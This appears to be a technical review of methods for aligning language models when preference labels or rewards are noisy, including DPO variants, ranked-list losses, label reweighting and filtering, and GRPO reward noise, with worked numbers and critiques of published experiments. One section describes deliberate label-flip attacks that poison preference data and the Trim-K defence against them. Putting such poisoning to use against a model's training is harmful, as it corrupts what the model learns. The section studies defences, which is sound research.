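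Suppose the model scores A 1.5 above D and ρ is 0.1. Under the robust loss, a label that ranks A first widens the gap with a push of 0.08, compared with 0.18 under ordinary DPO. A label that ranks D first narrows the gap with a push of 0.82 under both losses. Once a model has learned something, wrong labels are more common among those that contradict its ranking. The robust loss does not reduce the push from those labels, so their relative influence grows.

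Like conservative DPO, the loss restrains a model that would otherwise memorise its labels. For a single label, it stops widening the gap at log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 when ρ is 0.1 and 2.9 when ρ is 0.05.

With many labels per pair, however, the restraint makes the fitted gaps less accurate. The fitted win rate is 1 − ρ times the recorded one. If flips have lowered A's win rate over D from 82% to 66%, a ρ of 0.1 lowers the fitted rate further, to 59%. The fitted gap is then 0.38, compared with 0.66 for ordinary DPO and a true gap of 1.5. At this ρ, any pair with a recorded win rate between 50% and 56% is fitted as an exact tie.

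### What it does to a list

The same thing happens in longer lists, though less neatly, because a ranking can agree with the model in some places and not in others. These are the gradients in the worked example, where a negative number raises a score:

| Recorded order | Loss used | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Plackett-Luce | −0.54 | −0.22 | +0.10 | +0.67 |
| A, B, C, D | Robust, ρ = 0.1 | −0.33 | −0.20 | +0.02 | +0.51 |
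| D, A, B, C | Plackett-Luce | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.73 | −0.90 |
| D, A, B, C | Robust, ρ = 0.1 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.59 | −0.90 |

For the correct ranking, the robust loss weakens every push. For the ranking with a top-rank error, it leaves D's upward push at 0.90, because D comes first in both the recorded order and the worst plausible one. It also lowers A, which the ordinary loss raised slightly. On a list like this, the correction doesn't protect the model from the error at the top.

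### What the theory guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that training can minimise the robust loss efficiently when the scores are weighted sums of fixed features. The Plackett-Luce loss is then convex in the weights, so every local minimum is a global one. The worst-case part is also convex, because the maximum of several convex functions is convex. Training needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to get within ε of the lowest possible loss.

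If the model writes its own lists during training, changing its weights also changes which lists it sees, and the loss is no longer convex. Training is then guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes to the weights stop helping. The upper bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of K, the number of responses in each list, so going from two responses to four multiplies it by about 64, ignoring smaller terms. Real training may need far fewer steps.

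Both results concern how well training minimises the robust loss. Neither shows that a model with a low robust loss has learned the correct ranking. The calculations above for pairs suggest that such a model's score gaps will usually be too small.

### Tests with corrupted rankings

To test the loss, Wu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per prompt and scores from AI feedback. They corrupted a share of the training rankings in one of two ways. A near-tie corruption swapped the two neighbours with the closest scores. A top-rank corruption moved a lower response into first place. They then compared each trained model's order with the original ranking on held-out prompts, using Kendall's tau. These are the results for two sizes of the Qwen3 model:

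| Model | Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Original | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B | 40% near-tie | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| 0.6B | 100% near-tie | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| 0.6B | 40% top-rank | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| 0.6B | 100% top-rank | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B | Original | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
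| 8B | 40% near-tie | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 8B | 100% near-tie | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 8B | 40% top-rank | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 8B | 100% top-rank | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Near-tie errors did little harm. With the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss, the 8B model's tau fell from 0.362 to 0.322 when every training ranking contained one. When every ranking contained a top-rank error, tau fell to 0.103, so the model ordered about 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% without these errors.

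The corrupted rankings still contained much correct information. If the promoted response is equally likely to be any of the lower three, each pair of responses keeps its correct order in two thirds of the rankings. The Plackett-Luce loss used some of this information and DPO used almost none. DPO learns from one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, and after a top-rank error the chosen one is always wrong. The response that should have won is now second, so if the rejected response is the one ranked last, DPO never trains on the real winner.

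With a ρ of 0.05, the robust loss raised the 8B model's tau from 0.103 to 0.146 in this hardest case. On the original rankings, it lowered tau from 0.362 to 0.347. Doubling ρ to 0.10 removed the benefit and left tau at 0.076, lower than with the uncorrected loss.

Wu and colleagues do not report confidence intervals for these differences or repeated runs with different random seeds. Their appendix gives some idea of the uncertainty. It lists the 0.6B model with original rankings and a ρ of 0.10 a second time, with a tau of 0.261 instead of 0.284. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, DPO's tau rose from 0.333 to 0.365 when 40% of the rankings received near-tie errors, which is hard to explain except by chance. In the appendix's tests of different settings for the 0.6B model, the accuracy figures are all multiples of 1/300, so the test set there probably had 300 prompts. An average tau over 300 lists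 of four has a standard error of nearly 0.03. Offline training took about an hour per model, so repeating the main comparisons would have taken little time.

The direction of the results is more convincing than their size. Across the two Qwen3 models and two Qwen2.5 models, the robust loss with a ρ of 0.05 beat the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss in all 14 comparisons with corrupted rankings and did slightly worse in all four with original rankings. The comparisons share test prompts, so they are not independent, but chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent pattern. With a ρ of 0.10, the robust loss did worse than the ordinary one in nine of the 14 comparisons with corrupted rankings.

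The best ρ also depended little on the actual amount of noise. A value of 0.05 worked better than 0.10 even when every ranking was wrong. This makes sense if ρ mainly sets how much the loss limits the model's confidence. With 40% near-tie errors, the 0.6B model's tau was 0.274 at a ρ of 0.05, 0.226 at 0.3 and 0.103 at 0.5. At a ρ of 1 it was −0.053, no better than guessing, because the loss at that value no longer depends on the recorded ranking and is lowest when all the scores are equal.

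Wu and colleagues describe the method as a conservative regulariser. They did not compare it with ordinary label smoothing for lists, which would mix in the average loss over all orders instead of the loss on the worst order. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that using the worst order matters, because any mild restraint on confidence might work as well.

They also tested the models trained on original rankings with RewardBench, a set of questions about which of two responses is better. With a ρ of 0.05, the 0.6B model's average score rose from 61.2 to 62.6 and the 8B model's stayed at 62.0, so the small loss in tau did not carry over to this test.

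### When the model writes its own lists

In a second set of experiments, the model being trained wrote two or four responses to each prompt and a fixed reward model ranked them. Here the noise was whatever errors the reward model made. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| List size K | ρ | Reward model prefers it to the starting model | GPT-4 prefers it to the dataset's response | Tau with the reward model's order |
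|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 67.2% | 25.0% | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 66.0% | 25.0% | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 69.5% | 27.7% | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0 | 65.6% | 23.8% | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 65.2% | 24.2% | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 71.9% | 28.9% | 0.243 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 68.4% | 25.8% | 0.265 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the robust loss makes longer lists more reliable. With GPT-4 as the judge, going from two responses to four lowered the win rate by 1.2 points without the correction and raised it by 1.2 points with a ρ of 0.05. The win rates in the table are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts. If that is the size, each change amounts to three prompts, and the standard error of a single win rate is almost 3 points. When ties also count, lists of two beat lists of four at a ρ of 0.05, by 48.8% to 48.0%.

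The gain from ρ itself is larger but still uncertain. With lists of four, a ρ of 0.05 raised GPT-4's preference from 23.8% to 28.9%, while the untrained starting model scored 24.6%. For the 0.6B model, the best value was 0.02, which raised GPT-4's preference from 5.9% to 10.5%, but that value had almost no effect on the 8B model. Results judged by the reward model look better throughout, but they are weaker evidence because the same model also ranked the training lists.

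### Reweighting prompts and pairs

Most methods for robust preference training accept each label as given and instead treat the frequency of each example as uncertain. The adversary increases the loss by giving some examples more weight than they have in the dataset and others less.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) also uses total variation for this. Its TV-DR-DPO method moves a share ρ of the weight in each small batch from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. In a batch of ten with a ρ of 0.1, the easiest pair drops out and the hardest counts double. The aim is a model that still works when users' prompts differ from the training prompts. In the paper's tests on unfamiliar datasets, the clearest gains were in reasoning.

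Small batches bias this kind of loss, which makes it harder to optimise. The worst pairs in a batch are only a rough guide to the worst pairs in the whole dataset, so Mandal and colleagues need larger batches for more accurate results. The total number of samples in their guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. The robust Plackett-Luce loss avoids this problem because it finds the exact worst order within each list.

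In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) describe KLDPO, which measures the distance between distributions by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each pair gets a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is its loss and τ, here a temperature, controls how much the weights differ. When A scores 1.5 above D and τ is 1, a label that puts D first gets 4.5 times the weight of one that puts A first. When τ is 0.1, it gets more than three million times the weight.

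Giving high-loss pairs extra weight suits the problem that Xu, Vemuri and colleagues set out to solve, in which the people whose preferences count change after training. A pair with a high loss may come from a minority of raters whose views are common among later users. In one test, they trained small models on labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO's performance fell sharply, while KLDPO's held steady. But a high loss can also mean that the label is wrong, in which case the method gives extra weight to an error.

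*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents Dr. DPO, which reverses the sign and weights each pair by exp(−ℓ/β′), so pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking get less weight. In the paper's example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the second has a flipped label. With β′ at 0.1, their weights are about 2 and 0. Wu, Xie and colleagues call this a worst-case distribution, but it is the one with the smallest loss within the allowed distance, so Dr. DPO trains on the most favourable version of the data.

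The difference is easy to see in a batch with three correct labels and one wrong one, all comparing A with D, when the model scores A 1.5 higher:

| Loss | Share of the total push that comes from the wrong label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60% |
| Robust Plackett-Luce with K = 2, ρ = 0.1 | 77% |
| TV-DR-DPO, ρ = 0.1 | 71% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 87% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 25% |

With β′ at its default of 1, Dr. DPO maximises the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels, whereas ordinary DPO maximises the average log-probability. The push on each pair is then proportional to σ(d)σ(−d), which is the same for a label and its reverse. A wrong label therefore counts as much as a right one, and the model learns the order given by the majority of labels. If A beats D in 66% of the labels, the model ranks them correctly, but nothing in the loss stops the gap between them from growing,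 so the size of the gap means little. Dr. DPO also has the same weakness as flipping-aware DPO when the model is confidently wrong.

Wu, Xie and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia-2.8B, flipping up to 40% of the labels. They measured accuracy, which is the share of test pairs that the model puts in the recorded order, and win rate, which is how often GPT-4 chose the model's response over the dataset's preferred one.

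| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level. As in the CompassDPO comparison, most of its lead existed before any labels were flipped, and it grew only from 2.6 points to 3.6. The team takes the initial lead as a sign that the original labels contain errors. The win rates are harder to interpret because Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points when 40% of its labels were flipped, even though its accuracy fell by more than 7. At that noise level, Dr. DPO's model drifted no further from the reference model than DPO's did, so larger score gaps do not seem to explain the result.

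Wu and colleagues tested KLDPO and TV-DR-DPO on corrupted rankings. With top-rank errors in every list, the 8B model's tau was −0.016 for KLDPO and −0.056 for TV-DR-DPO, both below DPO's 0.039. One would expect this from methods that give wrong labels extra weight. On the original rankings and with near-tie errors, both did slightly better than DPO on this model. The team chose the settings in a separate search, where KLDPO did best with its own parameter τ set to 1, the weakest reweighting they tried. They did not test Dr. DPO, the only one of the three methods designed for wrong labels, so there is no direct comparison between discounting disputed labels and the robust Plackett-Luce loss on ranked lists.

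## Deciding which rankings to trust

Most of the losses described so far apply one noise rate, or one limit on the noise, to every label. But some labels are much more reliable than others, and developers who could tell them apart could treat them differently. The most direct way to find out which labels are reliable is to ask the judge the same question again.

### Repeating the ranking

In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) collected responses from seven language models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had GPT-4 rank each set of seven responses five times. The sampling temperature was zero, so little of the variation came from random word choice. Between rankings, only the order of the responses and the order in which GPT-4 had to comment on them changed.

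That was enough to change most of the rankings. Only 8.4% of top responses came first in all five rankings, and only 20.2% of bottom responses came last in all five. If the five rankings are independent, the response most likely to come first for a prompt had, on average, at most a 61% chance of doing so.

Devine measured the consistency of each prompt's rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. For five rankings of seven responses, the formula given earlier reduces to W = S/700, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the rank totals from their average of 20. Suppose the top two responses swap places in two of the five rankings, the bottom two do the same, and the middle three keep their places. The rank totals are 7, 8, 15, 20, 25, 32 and 33, so S is 676 and W is 0.97.

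On another prompt, one response always comes first and one always comes last, while the other five rotate so that each takes every middle place once. The totals are 5, 35 and five 20s, which gives an S of 450 and a W of only 0.64. By Kendall's W, this prompt is therefore less reliable, although its best and worst responses never change. This is a drawback because Devine trained only on the best and worst response to each prompt. The paper suggests checking agreement on those two directly might be simpler and work better.

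Those two responses were the ones with the highest and lowest Borda counts. A response's Borda count is its total points over all the rankings, where the last response in each ranking gets one point, the next one up gets two, and so on. Suppose a judge ranks the four responses in the worked example A, B, C, D twice and D, A, B, C once. A gets 11 points, B 8, D 6 and C 5, so A is correctly the best, but the one mistake makes C the worst instead of D. If the judge makes the same mistake once in five rankings, the totals for A, B, C and D are 19, 14, 9 and 8, and D is last again.

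Devine used ORPO, a pairwise method that needs no reference model, to train versions of an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model on all the prompts and on the 75%, 50% and 25% with the most consistent rankings. GPT-4 Turbo scored the models' answers out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks, in six languages. Devine also tested the models on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, in twelve languages.

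| Training data | Prompts | MT-Bench | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9% |

Training on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings gave the best MT-Bench score. A random half did worse in every language, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain this result. But the gain over training on all the prompts was only 0.2 points, and slightly more than half of it came from Russian, for which the test left out mathematics, coding and reasoning. In English, the consistent half and the full set scored the same. The Belebele results show no clear relation to the share of prompts used, so differences between training runs may explain much of their variation.

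The pairs in all four training sets were chosen using Borda counts from five rankings. The experiment therefore tests whether dropping inconsistent prompts helps, but doesn't show how much five rankings improve on one.

In the experiment, GPT-4 wrote one of the seven responses to each prompt and ranked all seven, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the finished models. GPT-4's responses had the highest average Borda count, 26.8 out of a possible 35, with the next model at 21.5. Repeating the rankings cannot reveal a judge's bias towards its own writing. Devine acknowledges that GPT-4 tends to have this bias and that the trained models may have overfitted to its preferences.

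The filter also changed the mix of languages. The most consistent quarter included 39 of the 86 Vietnamese prompts and 37 of the 85 Hebrew ones, but only 16 of the 97 English ones and 12 of the 94 French ones. Probably all seven models wrote good English and French, so their responses were close in quality, while some of them did worse in Vietnamese and Hebrew. If so, the filter mostly kept the prompts whose responses were easiest to tell apart.

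### Inferring which labels are right

Ranking everything five times is expensive. Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that even when several people have judged a pair, methods such as DPO usually treat a disputed pair the same as a unanimous one.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the reliability of a label from a single judgement. They assume that every pair has a correct label and that an annotator records it with probability η, the annotator's reliability. Let p be the probability that the model in training currently gives to the recorded label. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

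$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose an annotator is 80% reliable and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 20%. The weight for the label being right is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the weight for it being wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The two are equal, so w is one half.

The next step trains the model on both possible labels, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\ell_{\text{RE-PO}}=w\,\ell(d)+(1-w)\,\ell(-d)$$

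This is conservative DPO with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each label. The push towards the recorded label is w − p, which is 0.3 in the example, compared with 0.8 for ordinary DPO. Flipping-aware DPO with a flip rate of 20% gives exactly the same push. The two methods differ in that flipping-aware DPO predicts the flip rate from features of the pair, while RE-PO learns one rate per annotator.

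RE-PO then sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of that person's labels. Suppose the annotator above has three more labels, each with a probability of 80% under the model. Each of these has a w of 0.94, so the average of all four is 0.83, slightly above the initial 0.80. In practice, Cao's team moves the reliability a tenth of the way towards the average in each batch, then repeats the cycle. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when some relevant facts are hidden.

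Cao and colleagues prove that these updates recover the true reliability if the model's probabilities are already correct. This condition is demanding because training is meant to produce those correct probabilities. In a test with a small model and artificial label errors, the estimates still followed the true reliability closely, for one annotator and for two annotators of different quality.

For the main experiments, the team used pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts and applied RE-PO to four pairwise losses. Two of them, SimPO and CPO, do without a reference model. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the length of the responses:

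| Loss | Mistral-7B, standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight comparisons, and label smoothing beat RE-PO in two. The largest gain, 7 points for DPO on Mistral-7B, came with an initial reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1. Changing either setting reduced the gain to between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and at the two slowest update rates the unadjusted win rate fell slightly below that of ordinary DPO.

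These datasets don't record who labelled what, so the team treated all the labels as the work of one annotator. The gains in the table therefore can't come from telling good annotators from bad ones. In a second experiment on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, RE-PO raised the adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. The gains were similar with a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

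### A weight for a pair, a list or a person

RE-PO gives each pair its own weight. If a judge who is 80% reliable ranks the worked example D, A, B, C and the model's scores are correct, the three wrong pairs get a 0.47 (D over A), 0.60 (D over B) and 0.71 (D over C) probability of being right. The three correct pairs get between 0.87 and 0.92. Training can therefore discount the misplaced D while keeping most of what the ranking gets right about A, B and C. But the calculation treats the three wrong pairs as separate mistakes, even though a single misreading of D caused them all.

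One could instead give the whole ranking a single weight. This requires a model of how wrong rankings arise. If they are random orders, each of the 24 has a probability of 1/24 when the judge is wrong, and the Plackett-Luce model gives D, A, B, C a probability of 3.2% when the judge is right. Its weight is then

$$w=\frac{0.8\times 0.032}{0.8\times 0.032+0.2/24}\approx 0.75$$

The correct order gets 0.93, so a single weight for the whole list barely separates a ranking with a serious error from a correct one. Reducing that weight also discounts the pairs that the judge ordered correctly.

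A reliability score for each annotator combines evidence from many prompts, so it can reveal that someone clicks at random. Because one score covers all of a person's labels, it can't show that they make mistakes only on long responses. Estimating the score also takes many labels. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, an estimate from twenty labels has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even if someone can check every label.

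### Removing suspect pairs

A developer can also delete the labels that look wrong. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, the team behind the label-flipping tests on Reddit summaries and dialogue, alternate between training with a noise-tolerant loss and removing the pairs with the highest loss. They argue that ordinary DPO is a poor basis for this kind of filtering because its losses on correct and flipped labels overlap too much. Their loss adds a second term:

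$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[\ell(d)+\alpha\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

The added term, σ(−d), is the probability the model gives to the reverse of the recorded label. It never exceeds 1, so no single pair can dominate it. With α at 14, the value in the main experiments, this term largely determines the result. In the earlier batch of three correct labels and one wrong label, the wrong label supplies 30% of the total push, compared with 60% under ordinary DPO.

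After each round of training, the team removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each prompt whose pair was removed, the model writes several new responses. The team pairs each new response with each of the two originals, always marking the original as better, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

In a test on the Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. So 40% of the pairs that the ROPO filter removed had not been flipped, although some of those may have been wrong in the original dataset. If the experimenters had flipped 20% of the labels, the filter would reduce the share of flipped labels from 20% to 10%.

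GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with those of OpenAI's Davinci003 for the two dialogue datasets, and with the dataset's preferred responses for the summaries. These are the win rates before and after the team flipped 40% of the labels:

| Model and loss | UltraFeedback, no flips | 40% flipped | Alpaca, no flips | 40% flipped | Summaries, no flips | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
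| Mistral-7B, DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% | 69.8% | 65.8% | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, ROPO | 91.1% | 87.7% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 60.5% | 54.0% | 51.1% | 44.7% | 56.8% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, ROPO | 68.9% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 54.5% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

ROPO lost at most 3.4 points, while DPO lost between 4 and 22. As with Dr. DPO and CompassDPO, ROPO had much of its lead before any labels were flipped, especially on the summaries. The team takes this as a sign of errors in the original labels. The new pairs may also contribute to the lead, because they train the model to prefer the dataset's responses to its own, and the summary test compares the model's output with those same responses.

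The team also added the parts of ROPO one at a time, using Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback:

| Training | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| ROPO's loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| ROPO's loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Most of the protection against flipped labels came from the loss, which limits the effect of every disputed label. Filtering, which removes selected labels, added less, although Liang and colleagues call it the most effective part of the method. In their table, with 40% of the labels flipped, the loss alone added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7. With 20% flipped, the loss added 1.4 points and filtering another 0.6.

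### Defending against deliberate flips

An attacker who flips labels will choose the ones that do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed Trim-K for this case in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Here K is the number of pairs to remove, not the number of responses in a list, and it must be at least the number of flips.

The method relies on a simple property of the DPO loss. A correct label and its flipped version push the gap in opposite directions, and the strengths of the two pushes always add up to 1, like the 0.18 and 0.82 for A and D. If the scores are weighted sums of fixed features, flipping a label therefore always changes the gradient by the same amount:

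$$s=\beta\,\lVert\psi(y_w)-\psi(y_l)\rVert$$

Here ψ is the list of a response's features, and the bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists. Swapping winner and loser doesn't change s, so developers can calculate it before training, even from labels that an attacker has changed. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest s, whether or not their labels were flipped, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps the large-s pairs but gives them less weight.

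Yang's team proves a limit on how far any attack with at most K flips can move the gradient from its value on clean data. The limit has two parts, one for the flips that trimming misses and one for the good data that it removes. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker makes more than K flips, but setting K too high makes the method discard useful pairs unnecessarily.

In the main experiments, the team flipped 30% of the labels on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, which they describe as a stress test. They then measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a model trained on clean labels. In the first attack, they flipped the pairs with the largest s. Trim-K lowered the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version lowered it to 0.064. But Trim-K removes these same pairs, so the test was as favourable to it as possible. In the second attack, the team chose flips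 to steer the model towards a particular target. For this test they added a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters, and trimming lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

The policies in these experiments scored sentence embeddings, lists of 384 numbers that each represent a text, and did not generate text. The main theory covers only policies of this kind, and the team describes its tests on small nonlinear ones as preliminary. The versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped, but in smaller attacks the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack itself.

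### When a model confirms its own mistakes

RE-PO and ROPO use the model being trained to estimate which of its training labels are correct. If the model has learned a mistake, these methods discount or remove the correct labels that contradict it. Flipping-aware DPO and Dr. DPO have the same weakness. Suppose the model wrongly scores D four points above A, and an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 says that A is better. RE-PO gives this correct label a 14% chance of being right. The push towards the correct ranking is 0.12, compared with 0.98 for ordinary DPO, so the mistake takes much longer to correct. ROPO would probably remove the pair.

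Cao and colleagues accept that RE-PO might fail if the starting model were badly misaligned, but say that they started from instruction-tuned models with reasonable preferences, that the estimated reliabilities stayed stable over a wide range of settings, and that the method coped with the errors they added. The labels can also cause it to fail. With DPO, every implicit score begins at zero, so at first all labels from one annotator get the same weight, and any mistake that RE-PO later reinforces must come from the labels. Scattered errors are unlikely to cause this, since other labels contradict them. A shared bias towards long responses is more dangerous because the model can learn it early, after which labels without the bias look wrong.

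A high loss may also mean that a label is correct but hard to learn. The loss alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, and removing hard examples can do harm. Stiennon and colleagues reported that filtering made their reward model less accurate. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt written to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might drop because its label is wrong. They use the new pair to keep such prompts in the dataset. But this replaces the original comparison with the easiest one available, and it assumes that both original responses are better than anything the model now writes. They also concede that removing a fixed 20% may be too much or too little when the noise rate is unknown.

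Trim-K avoids self-confirmation because its scores depend neither on the labels nor on what the model has learned. But it still discards correct labels. It removes the pairs whose responses differ most in their features, and some of these may be the clearest comparisons in the dataset.

Minority preferences are the hardest case, because they aren't mistakes. If 60% of annotators prefer A to D and 40% prefer D, ordinary DPO settles on a probability of 60% for A. The term that ROPO adds would push this to 100% if used alone. Liang and colleagues write that they keep a small share of the DPO loss partly because it might prevent discrimination against minorities. However, the combined loss still settles on 88% with α at 14, and on 80% with α at 6, the lowest value they tested. They found that lower values worked better for dialogue, where tastes presumably differ more than for summaries.

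RE-PO assumes that each pair has one correct label. On MultiPref, it gave most annotators a reliability close to 1 and a smaller group much lower values. Cao and colleagues describe the smaller group as noisy, but their evidence is that these annotators' labels conflict with the model's preferences, which would also be true of annotators with different tastes.

RE-PO can train the model against the preferences of an annotator who disagrees with the majority, rather than just ignoring them. Suppose the model has learned from the majority to score A 1.5 above D, and one annotator consistently prefers responses that the model scores 1.5 lower than the alternative. Three full updates lower the estimate of this annotator's reliability from 0.90 to 0.67, then 0.31, then 0.09. Once the estimate is below one half, RE-PO in effect reverses the annotator's labels, so each time they choose D, training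 lowers D's score relative to A's.

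## Noisy rewards when groups of sampled responses are scored

The methods described so far mostly learn from previously recorded preferences. In online reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses throughout training, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Errors in the scores affect what the model writes next, so the effect of a small, repeated error can grow.

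### The group-relative advantage

A widely used method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, for example 16. The scorer gives each response a reward r, and training turns the rewards into group-relative advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation. Training then moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

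$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

A positive advantage raises a response's probability and a negative one lowers it. Most versions limit how far one step can change the model, and many add a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

If the rewards in the worked example equal the true scores, their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.56. The advantages of A, B, C and D are then 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If a scorer added ten to all four rewards, the advantages would stay the same, because subtracting the mean removes any error that the whole group shares.

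### What noise does to a group

Other errors stay in. Suppose each reward is the true score plus an independent random error. The correlation between noisy and true rewards is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

When the errors have the same spread as the true scores, each response's average advantage in a large group shrinks to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its clean value. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, A gets a higher reward than D about 97% of the time, but a higher reward than B only about 74% of the time.

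The correlation falls towards zero as the responses become more alike, but GRPO's updates don't get smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group's advantages the same spread, whether the rewards differ by several points or by thousandths of a point. Four equally good responses with rewards of 1.015, 1.010, 1.005 and 1.000 get the same advantages as A, B, C and D, although their rewards differ only because of noise.

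A variant called Dr. GRPO ("Done Right") subtracts the mean but leaves out this division. Another option is to replace the rewards with ranks, from 4 for the highest to 1 for the lowest, and then apply the GRPO formula. The table compares them on the worked example, on the four equally good responses, and on a group in which the reward model gives D a score of 5.0 instead of 0:

| Group | Method | A | B | C | D |
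|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | GRPO | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Correct rewards | Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Correct rewards | Ranks | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Equally good responses | GRPO | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Equally good responses | Dr. GRPO | +0.0075 | +0.0025 | −0.0025 | −0.0075 |
| Equally good responses | Ranks | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
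| D scored 5.0 | GRPO | −0.28 | −0.57 | −0.85 | +1.70 |
| D scored 5.0 | Dr. GRPO | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 | +3.00 |
| D scored 5.0 | Ranks | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | +1.34 |

Ranks limit the damage from one extreme reward, so A keeps a positive advantage even though D now ranks first. But ranks treat a near-tie as a full difference, just as GRPO does. Dr. GRPO handles near-ties much better but extreme rewards worse.

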